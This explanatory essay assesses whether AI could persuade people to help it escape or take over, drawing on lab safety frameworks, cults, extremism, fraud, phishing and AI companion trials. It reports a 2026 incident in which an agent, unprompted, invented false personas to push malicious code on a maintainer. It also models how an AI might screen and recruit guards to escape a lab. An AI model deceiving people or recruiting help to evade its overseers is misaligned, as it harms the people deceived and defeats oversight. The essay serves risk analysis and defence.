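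Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even listed as a subject for further research, and argued that protecting only against threats one can describe in detail is bound to fail. The new criteria suit sudden disasters better than slow ones. An AI that gradually gained a whole government's trust wouldn't do instantaneous harm, though the result might be impossible to undo.

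In May 2026, OpenAI again listed harmful manipulation as a risk, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Manipulation is the only one of the framework's four systemic risks without graded levels of danger. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

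In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, mainly because of cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, about the company's most capable model at the time, still linked to the framework's 2025 version, which leaves out persuasion.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction and added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such a model, since manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society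 can defend itself. Gemini 3 Pro didn't come close to the level that would have triggered further assessment.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI are mainly concerned with human misuse, such as election interference. Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, and its separate rules for misaligned models focus on whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight. OpenAI classes deception by models as a loss-of-control risk. Neither company has a threshold for how well a model can persuade the people who guard it. A company could therefore follow its own rules on manipulation and still know little about the cases of the resistant guard and the trusted adviser.

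### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a government cybersecurity test, although nobody had told them to. The test, run by AISI, required agents to break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

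In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real, publicly available software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

Another user had warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies him as a 24-year-old student in Texas. The agent argued with him under one false name, then defended itself under another. The student didn't know he was dealing with an AI, and he began to doubt his judgement because two people seemed to disagree with him. He then confirmed that he had been right by running the code in a safe environment and examining it with help from Claude, another Anthropic model.

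This is much better evidence that an AI will try to manipulate people than any test in which researchers tell it to. The agent was trying to finish its task, and deceiving people was one of the ways it found to do that. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't independent cases.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by the intended route, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that problem. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent understood that its targets were real. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

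The incident supports the critics, because the agent failed to persuade people who were alert. But the student's moment of doubt shows that invented witnesses can make someone waver even when he is right. He recovered because he could test the code himself. A politician whose AI says an aide is disloyal has no equally simple way to check.

The student's use of Claude gives some support to LeCun's hope that AI assistants will protect people from hostile AI. The assistant that helped the student came from the same company as the attacker, so models from the same company don't always work together, though one case can't show how often they would.

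Human attackers have succeeded at something similar by being more patient. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a small but widely used piece of software. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow, and he gave Jia Tan partial control of the project. In March 2024 an engineer investigating a slight delay on his computer discovered that Jia Tan had hidden a way for intruders to get in. The agent in the AISI test spent at most a few days on its attempt. An AI that could do useful work for years might look much less suspicious.

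AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The student wasn't one of the agent's original targets, and the agent couldn't have known in advance who would examine the code. One suspicious person was enough to spoil the plan, as in the earlier calculation about guards who report an approach.

### Phishing

Phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, usually reach people who are thinking about something else. Researchers measure how often these emails work by sending harmless imitations and counting how many people click.

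In October 2023 IBM's security team reported a trial at a healthcare company. About 11% of employees clicked on a link in an email written by AI, compared with 14% for one written by the team's specialists. Employees also reported the AI-written email as suspicious more often (59% compared with 52%).

A year later, AI had caught up with human experts in a small experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, who sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. When an AI had researched the recipient and written a personal message, 54% clicked the link. Human experts' messages did equally well, while only 12% of those sent ordinary phishing emails clicked. Each group had only about 25 people, so these percentages are rough.

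In 2025 Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested emails written by commercial chatbots on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The three studies can't show a trend because they used different people and different kinds of email. All of them used models much weaker than those available by late 2026.

Even the lower figures are enough for an attacker who needs only one success. If 20 people each have an independent 10% chance of clicking, there is about an 88% chance that at least one clicks.

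In the IBM trial, far more people reported the AI's email than clicked on it. But reports may come too late, because someone has to read and act on them, while a click takes only a second.

These rates don't contradict Mercier's view that people check what others tell them. Checking takes attention, and someone with a full inbox may not do it. Phishing also requires people to believe little beyond who sent the email.

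Phishing results are therefore most relevant to scenarios in which an AI needs to get into a computer system or have an unsuspecting person do a small job. They provide almost no evidence about whether it could recruit a knowing accomplice. They also make a guard's resistance to persuasion less important, since an AI trying to escape may do better to write to a distracted colleague. A laboratory can protect itself by ensuring that no single click or person can release the AI.

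## Cults, violent extremism and long frauds

In March 1997, 38 followers of Marshall Applewhite killed themselves alongside him in a California mansion, believing that their souls would board a spacecraft. As far as anyone knows, nobody forced them. Their group, Heaven's Gate, was more than 20 years old, and several of the dead had belonged to it for most of that time. Years of talk persuaded these people to kill themselves, even if Bryan Caplan is right that no ten words could make him do it.

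Cults, violent extremism and long frauds are the best evidence that some people can be persuaded to do more than the small average effects in experiments suggest. Researchers can't ask participants to give up their savings, families or lives, but outside the laboratory some people do give these up for a cause or a stranger. An AI that needed only a handful of accomplices might look for such people. Its chances would depend on how rare they are and whether the ones it found could do anything useful.

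### How many people join

In the 1970s many British and American parents feared that the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, was brainwashing their children. Young members, nicknamed Moonies, gave up careers to sell flowers in the street and agreed to marry people they had never met. The sociologist Eileen Barker got to know one member who had a good history degree from Cambridge.

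*Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) describes how Barker came to study the church. Its members invited her, but she insisted on independent funding and on a full membership list from which she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

Barker also followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them didn't join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of her book *The Making of a Moonie* in The Spectator (1984), 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Few joined even though the hosts never left guests alone and showered them with compliments.

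The psychiatrist Marc Galanter got similar results in the United States. Of 104 workshop guests, 74 left after the first weekend, 21 left later and nine joined. The 21 who left later had accepted the church's teachings about as readily as the nine who joined, but they had closer ties to people outside it.

These guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church. Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* quotes an estimate that fewer than one in 200 people who visited a Moonie centre were still in the movement two years later. Most people who met a Moonie in the street presumably never visited a centre. Many people believed that Britain had tens or hundreds of thousands of Moonies, so indignant listeners rang in when Barker said on the radio that there were fewer than 150.

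Some opponents of the church thought the 4% in these figures was remarkably high for a process that began with a weekend of talks, and they have a point. A year of workshops around one city produced about 40 people who were still working full time for the church two years later. That is a poor result for anyone trying to convert a country, but a takeover plot might need fewer than 40 people.

### Friends first, beliefs later

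Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied the same church when it had only just arrived in America. It was so obscure that its first missionary won only five fully committed converts in two years. Lofland and Stark observed the group and interviewed converts, their families and people who had lost interest. They concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions:

1. The person feels a lasting and painful gap between their life and the life they want.
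2. They tend to see their problems in religious terms.
3. They have started looking for a new religious answer.
4. They meet the group at a turning point, such as after failing an exam or losing a business.
5. They become attached to one or more members.
6. They have no close ties to outsiders who might hold them back, or those ties have stopped mattering.
7. They spend time with members every day.

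Lofland and Stark compare the conditions to a funnel, because each leaves fewer possible recruits. The first six can produce what they call a verbal convert, who sincerely professes the faith but does nothing for it. Only daily contact produces a total convert, who puts their life at the group's disposal. One woman who had shown some interest took about 11 months to agree to move into the group's shared house. She was completely dedicated within two months of moving in, and later left for Germany as a missionary.

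Many converts grew fond of members while still finding the teachings strange. Lofland and Stark write that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Relationships outside the group could keep people from joining. A newly married student was close to joining, but his wife was uncomfortable with the group. One night he tearfully announced that he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true and took months to stop believing it.

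The evidence for the model is weak. Lofland and Stark had full information on only 15 converts, and they built the model from the same people it was supposed to explain. According to Breschel, Lofland later said that the model wasn't meant for wider use. When Rudy (1984) compared it with ten case studies of conversion in different groups, only attachment to members and intensive contact with them seemed necessary.

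An AI could offer contact at any hour of the day. *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that a god who actually answers prayers would attract believers much more easily than other gods do. But the essay also says that adults are hard to convert and that religions have grown largely through births and conquest. Moonie recruits also shared meals and a home with their new friends, which they couldn't do with a chatbot.

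### The dispute over brainwashing

Brainwashing, in the popular sense, is a technique so powerful that its victims can't resist it or recover without help. In the 1970s and 1980s some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up their new faith. According to Barker, many of those children went back to their movements more fanatical than before. Her figures show that the church's methods were not brainwashing in this sense, since most guests resisted them and most converts later left without being kidnapped.

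In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Richardson argues that people also had selfish reasons to believe in brainwashing. The belief let parents and former members avoid blaming themselves, and it gave rival religions a way to attack the groups accused of it. These motives may explain why the idea was so popular, but they don't show that it was false.

*Brainwashing* can also mean something less dramatic. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* argues that an organisation can turn someone into a "highly deployable agent" by combining a new world view, members who report on each other, and punishments. This could be true even if most people left at the start. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Galanti offers some support for a view in between. She attended a three-day workshop in California under a false identity. She didn't find the brainwashing she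 had expected, but the members' subtle social pressure affected her more than she anticipated.

Some recruiters also lied. Around San Francisco they often hid which movement they belonged to, which was plainly manipulation.

Several sociologists now think that heavy control better explains why people stay in a group than why they join. If so, an AI would struggle to keep recruits by using a cult's methods. It could watch them through their phones, but it would need other people, or a lot of blackmail, to stop them from leaving.

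### Aum Shinrikyo

In 1990 Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, stood for parliament with 24 of his followers. All 25 lost, and Asahara got 1,783 votes. He persuaded few voters, but he was already attracting scientists and doctors from good universities. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan, and more than 1,000 of them had given up their homes and possessions to live in its communes.

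Aum's chemists learned to make sarin, a nerve gas. Members released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. The five men who released the gas in Tokyo were capable people with good careers ahead of them, and they did it because their leader told them to. One was a heart surgeon, and others had studied physics.

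Aum still failed at most of what it attempted. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they used a strain meant for vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The factory they built to make tens of tonnes of sarin never worked properly. The gas in the Tokyo attack was impure because they had made it in a hurry, expecting a police raid. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed former Aum leaders for a 2011 report and concluded that Aum's strict hierarchy had made weapons programmes easy to start and fund, but had distorted the way members ran and judged them.

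This is only partly reassuring. Aum had money, obedient staff and years to work, but it lacked technical competence, which a very capable AI could supply. The police were also slow. In 1989, Aum members murdered a lawyer campaigning against the group, along with his wife and baby son, and the police didn't solve the case until 1995.

But Aum's leaders used more than persuasion. They gave followers drugs, locked some of them up, and had a member killed when he wanted to leave. Mass murder brought them no closer to power. Police raided Aum's buildings two days after the Tokyo attack and arrested Asahara within two months.

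### From radical opinions to violence

Most people with extreme opinions never do anything violent about them. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko therefore treat radical opinion and radical action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause to people who feel a personal duty to fight for it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists, to terrorists. Someone can be near the top of one pyramid and at the bottom of the other.

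Far more people say that violence is justified than take part in it. In a 2011 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of Muslim American adults said that violence against civilians in defence of Islam was never justified, while 8% said that it was often or sometimes justified. Pew estimated that there were 1.8 million Muslim American adults, so the 8% would be about 144,000 people. The sociologist Charles Kurzman counted 193 Muslim Americans involved in violent plots in roughly the ten years after the attacks of September 2001. Even if all 193 thought such violence was justified, only about one in 750 people with that opinion joined a plot in that decade.

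McCauley and Moskalenko also found that some people act without first holding radical opinions. They may want revenge, excitement or status, or they may follow someone they love. This fits the petition experiments, in which changing opinions and getting people to act were largely separate skills.

Friends and relatives do much of the recruiting. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman collected biographies of jihadists in the early 2000s and found that about two-thirds had joined through friendships, and many others through family. The internet hasn't replaced such ties. In a 2017 study of 223 convicted terrorists in Britain, Paul Gill and colleagues found that those who had learned from extremist material online were more likely than the others to have met extremists in person.

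A few recruiters have worked entirely by text. According to the researchers Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens and Seamus Hughes, at least eight of 38 Islamic State-inspired plots in the United States between 2014 and early 2017 involved online contact with the group's members abroad. In France, a recruiter in Syria or Iraq helped bring together two 19-year-olds who murdered a priest in Normandy in July 2016, reportedly only days after they met. This is about the closest historical parallel to an AI directing accomplices through a phone. But both men had tried to reach Syria before, so the recruiter was directing people who already wanted to fight.

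In many American cases, the helpful stranger who encouraged a plot was an FBI informant or undercover agent. These operations show that a patient stranger can lead some people a long way towards violence. They also give extremists reason to distrust anyone who offers to help with an attack. An AI, in turn, couldn't easily tell which of its recruits worked for the police.

### Romance and investment fraud

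Fraud provides better evidence of what strangers can do by text over several months. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a man called Simon who looked for company online after his wife of 43 years died. He almost immediately met "Emily", who stole $800,000 from him over the next few months, including $185,000 he had borrowed. Another fraudster then offered to help him recover the money for a fee. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) reports that Simon was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

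Simon met several of Lofland and Stark's conditions, though no religion was involved. He was lonely and at a turning point, he became attached to someone, and nobody close to him stepped in. Mercier could accept this example too. In a passage quoted by Traditions of Conflict, he says that changing people's plans takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust", along with expertise and good arguments. Romance fraudsters spend months building that trust because they know they need it.

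The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest American losses, based on complaints to its internet crime centre:

| Type of fraud | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | About $118,500 |
| Romance and other false relationships | 23,159 | $929 million | About $40,100 |

These categories overlap, since a false romance often leads to a false investment. Fraud involving cryptocurrency investments alone cost Americans $7.2 billion. The fraudster starts a conversation, moves it to a messaging app and eventually recommends a fake trading site that shows fake profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudster demands taxes and fees.

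The fake profits get around a defence that Mercier considers important. A sceptical victim can check the investment by looking at the account, which seems to be growing. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5's fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts fools people in the same way.

Averages are misleading here as well. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, put romance scam losses at only $2,020 per person, which is probably the median. Most victims seem to lose fairly small amounts, while a few lose nearly everything.

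Official totals probably miss most fraud, because victims often tell nobody. People reported $15.9 billion in losses to the FTC in 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites the agency's estimate that the true cost in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

Successful romance fraud is still rare in any one year. The FBI's 23,159 complaints amount to about one for every 12,000 American adults. Even if the true number of victims were 20 times higher, that would be one adult in 600. Nobody knows how many people fraudsters approached to find these victims.

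The fraudsters aren't necessarily especially persuasive either. According to the FBI, criminal gangs in Southeast Asia force human trafficking victims to do much of this work. If unwilling workers can talk strangers out of their life savings, an AI wouldn't need superhuman persuasive skill to do the same.

In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being deceived. One was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. But the warnings often worked, and the FBI estimates that they saved people about $226 million that year. An outsider with evidence can evidently change a victim's mind even after months of deception, if the outsider finds out in time.

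Societies can also make fraud harder. *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026) reports that losses in Singapore fell from more than $500 million in the first half of 2025 to $410.6 million in the first half of 2026. About eight in ten victims handed over the money themselves, so the criminals still relied mostly on persuasion rather than hacking.

### Screening for the few

Many fraudulent emails tell a ridiculous story about a fortune trapped in Nigeria. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, found in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that 51% of the scam emails on one website mentioned Nigeria. Anyone skilled enough to run such a fraud could choose a less notorious country, so Herley suggests that the fraudsters want most people to laugh and delete the email.

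Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to days or weeks of correspondence. A fraudster loses money on people who reply and then become suspicious. An absurd email puts those people off at the start, so the ones who answer are unusually likely to pay.

Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 would pay if a fraudster worked on them. Each failed attempt costs the fraudster $1, and each success brings in $9 after costs. Herley assumes that the fraudster, shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, would pick the right one 90% of the time. The fraudster then makes the most money by working only on people who look very promising.

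| | Works on everyone | Works on the most promising |
|---|---|---|
| People he works on | 10,000 | 163 |
| People who pay | 100 | 34 |
| Success rate | 1% | 21% |
| Gain from successes | $900 | $306 |
| Cost of failures | $9,900 | $129 |
| Overall result | $9,000 loss | $177 profit |

Screening raises the fraudster's success rate from one in 100 to about one in five without making anyone easier to persuade. This explains how persuasion can fail with nearly everyone and still support a large criminal industry. However, screening also makes him miss 66 of the 100 people who would have paid.

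Herley's argument is a model, and he didn't ask fraudsters why they write as they do. But if AI did the work and conversations cost nothing, his model implies that a fraudster would have no reason to screen. The fraudster could work on all 10,000 people, which would also put the 66 who escaped in danger.

An AI recruiting for a secret plot would have a different problem. Its conversations might be nearly free, but Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* counts the risk of being reported among a fraudster's costs, and for a plotter that risk could be ruinous. In the earlier example, an AI that approached guards one at a time had about a 5% chance of success, because 20% would report it and only 1.1% would agree. Now suppose the AI first chats with many guards about ordinary things, which gives them nothing to report, and approaches only the most promising.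 If 20% of these agree and 20% report it, the AI's chance of success rises to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 50%.

The difficulty is knowing who is a promising target. Herley points out that a fraudster learns this from earlier victims, and can't find enough of them when victims are very rare. In one of his examples, only one person in 100,000 would pay, and 96% of those who would pay escape because looking for them costs too much. Hardly anyone has helped an AI escape from a laboratory, so an AI would have few examples to study, and each mistake could expose it.

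Defenders can make this harder by planting decoys. Herley recommends wasting fraudsters' time with people who only pretend to be fooled, and calculates that making real victims ten times rarer can cut the number of them a fraudster finds about a thousandfold. An AI company could similarly have a few trusted employees pose as lonely or resentful, and see whether its models tried to recruit them.

### Would the recruits hold the right posts?

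Cults and terrorist groups mostly recruit people who come to them, such as a religious seeker who walks into a meeting or an angry teenager who contacts a fighter abroad. An AI that needs a guard's help can't count on any guard being lonely or angry. Groups also give recruits company and status, which an AI working alone may struggle to provide. But an AI could keep in touch with millions of people for months, until one of them lost a job or a spouse and might be easier to persuade.

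Conversion also tends to remove people from useful jobs. Lofland and Stark's converts did menial work and often joined after failing at something else. Barker's Cambridge graduate gave up his career prospects, and many of Aum's scientists left their laboratories to live in communes. An AI that wanted an engineer's access would have to convert the engineer while keeping them in their job and in contact with colleagues and family, who could still pull them back, as the student's wife did.

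A reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do* imagined an AI bringing together five capable people who would never otherwise have trusted each other. The reader thought security experts and engineers would be the most useful recruits, but also had the personal impression that they were unusually resistant to becoming attached to AI.

Some people have done great damage while staying in their jobs. In 2023 Shan Hanes, the chief executive of a small bank in Kansas, fell for a cryptocurrency fraud. He took money from his church and an investment club, then sent the fraudsters about $47 million of the bank's money in about two months. A customer he asked for a loan recognised the fraud and warned the bank's board, but too late to save the bank. Hanes seems to have believed that he would get the money back. The fraudsters needed only his greed and his authority over the staff who made the transfers,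 and he never adopted a cause.

Spies have also recruited people for particular posts. In 1968 an East German agent began a relationship with Gabriele Gast, a West German student. She later joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service, rose to a senior position and passed secrets to East Germany until 1990. Her recruiters had met her in person and could wait for years. An AI might be able to wait as long, if people left it running.

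The number of suitable posts matters as much as the share of people who would agree. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help an AI to escape after months of persuasion. If only 1,000 people in the world have the necessary access, and they are no different from anyone else, the chance that even one of them would help is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 10%.

If one person in 200 agreed to help, the same share as among visitors to the Moonie centres, the AI could expect five helpers from a pool of 1,000 people. Almost anyone can do simpler work, such as renting a server or receiving a parcel, so for those tasks the AI could choose from 100 million people. Even at the lower rate of one in 10,000, it would have 10,000 helpers.

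Some of those helpers wouldn't know what they were doing. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to what seemed to be a property company. The FBI found that the owner of the receiving account was also a fraud victim, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The bank froze the account. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the banks could recall the money because the first fraud had been reported.

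## Long relationships with AI companions

Romance fraudsters spend months earning a victim's trust, while most experiments with AI persuaders last less than half an hour. An AI companion, a chatbot with which a person has an ongoing personal relationship, also has months to earn trust, and it doesn't have to approach strangers because its users come to it. If trust built up over months makes people much easier to persuade, trials of single conversations underestimate how persuasive an AI could be.

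### How many people have one

Estimates of how many people have AI companions depend heavily on what counts as companionship. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, which would be about 70 million people. Of these users, 31% (about one in 12 adults online) consider their chatbot a friend, and another 15% say the relationship is "more complicated" than that.

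Shimabukuro (2026) objects that the centre's list of purposes includes entertainment, so someone who asks for a limerick about a cat could count as a companion user. Shimabukuro prefers a Pew survey from February 2026, in which 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice. That would still be about 27 million people. In the same survey, 24% of adults used chatbots daily, whatever the purpose (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026).

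In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of 2,028 British adults surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4% daily; 4% of British adults is about two million people. Most of these users had turned to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT rather than an app made for companionship. The chatbot someone confides in may therefore also help with their work and answer their questions about the news, which would give it more opportunities to influence them than a separate companionship app would have.

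### Four weeks with a chatbot

Two large trials have followed people for a month. In the first, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

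People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how the month would have gone without one. Most people became only slightly attached, with average dependence after the first week at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

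Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour instead. They altered the internal activity of a freely available model, Llama 3.1, to turn its warmth up or down. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in a continuing bond. The cold ones were formal and did none of this. For four weeks, 2,028 participants talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either their emotional lives or British politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

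| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believing that AIs are conscious and have feelings | +4.9 |
| Relying on the AI, for example by acting on its advice | +2.7 |

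In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only four points. Sadness at the end of conversations nevertheless grew over the month, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a mild addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. They classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern. Some people would be classed this way by chance because ratings fluctuate, so the comparison between groups is more informative. For every 11 people who discussed their emotions with a warm AI rather than politics with a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern.

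At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Some were surely just being polite, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked with it only once.

The warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month.

The small change in beliefs about consciousness is the most relevant result for takeover scenarios, because people who believe that an AI can suffer may be more reluctant to confine it or switch it off. After a month with a warm chatbot, people were somewhat more inclined to think that AIs in general can feel pleasure and pain, though the report describes no attempt to persuade them of this. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief, so repeated contact seems to have mattered in this case.

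Both trials also suggest limits. In Kirk and colleagues' British trial, the warmest version put people off, and moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. The two trials also found different effects of intimate conversation. Emotional topics raised reliance by nearly nine points compared with politics in the British trial, while in the MIT and OpenAI trial, people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The comparison groups differ, so both results could be right, but it would be hard to derive a reliable method of making people dependent from them.

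A month may also be too short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But the researchers didn't assign people to have companions, and almost two-thirds of the original group didn't take the second survey. Of the 439 who did, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so these bonds seem an unreliable basis for a takeover plan that depends on years of loyalty.

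### Does familiarity make people easier to persuade?

Unlike the two month-long trials, the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues tried to change people's minds about a chosen subject, using hidden arguments about universal basic income. In the four weeks before the arguments began, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The hidden arguments had a somewhat larger effect on people who trusted the assistant (0.060 standard deviations) than on those who didn't (0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up, which is evidence against the idea that small nudges accumulate, at least when most people encounter only one or two of them.

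The trial provides only limited evidence about trust. The single open conversation, which worked ten times better, was with a separate chatbot inside the final survey rather than with the assistant people had used for three months. Velez and colleagues therefore didn't test whether a familiar assistant that argues openly is more persuasive than an unfamiliar one, which is the comparison that matters most for the trusted-adviser scenario.

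Other trials have measured whether people follow a chatbot's advice, rather than whether it changes their opinions. In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had people discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters later said they had followed its advice. But they had wanted advice, and presumably got suggestions that suited them. The result shows that people will act on what a chatbot tells them, but not that it could get them to do something they would otherwise have refused to do.

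Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied what makes people feel close to an AI adviser. On five consecutive days, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about relationships. Some talked with a version that remembered earlier conversations, some with one that had read their answers to a long personal questionnaire, and the rest with one that knew nothing about them. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on how often they had talked with it than on what it knew. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that giving the AI a memory made little difference to most outcomes. Repeated conversations may therefore contribute more to an AI's influence than its knowledge of the target, which defenders of takeover scenarios often stress.

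Long use can also change whom people listen to. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,364 people to three weeks of conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. People seem to have been drawn to the flattering AI because they felt understood, rather than because it made them surer of their opinions. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that such shifts reinforce themselves, because each good experience with an AI makes a person more likely to turn to it again.

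The shift is small, but it concerns people outside the relationship, who are most often the ones who rescue someone from a cult or fraud. If a companion gradually became its user's main confidant, other people would contradict it less often, even if its arguments didn't improve.

Longer trials of open persuasion have begun. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians each debate one subject with one AI once a week for four weeks, and published the conversations. After each debate, participants estimated how much their opinion had changed. These estimates, like those in the 1979 death penalty experiment, are a poor substitute for measuring opinions before and after, and the study had no control group that talked about something else.

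### An imitation of a romance scam

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to recruitment, which is also the smallest. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders in the romance fraud industry and found that 87% of the workforce did routine conversation that AI could take over. They then tested whether an AI could do this work well.

For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two new acquaintances. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI. Both followed the same general approach of friendly, attentive conversation, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers agreed when the AI asked, and four when the human did. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

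With so few people, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the humans. The AI and the humans also recommended different apps, and one app may have been more appealing. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they probably weren't as good as experienced fraudsters. Installing an app for a friend is also a very small favor.

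Still, the AI had a goal that the volunteers didn't share or know about, spent a week building trust, and then made a request that many of them granted. Few other studies combine all three. The trial supports the scenarios in which an AI finds unwitting helpers for small jobs, especially since the AI in the trial hid what it was. Gressel and colleagues didn't test whether people would be harder to persuade if they knew their companion was an AI.

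### What the companies see

Companies that run chatbots can look for rare reactions that a 2,000-person trial would miss. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of users who showed signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converted two of these rates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

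In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI to sort 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied conversations rather than people, looking for ones that could leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

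| What the company looked for | Rate | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 people |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people |
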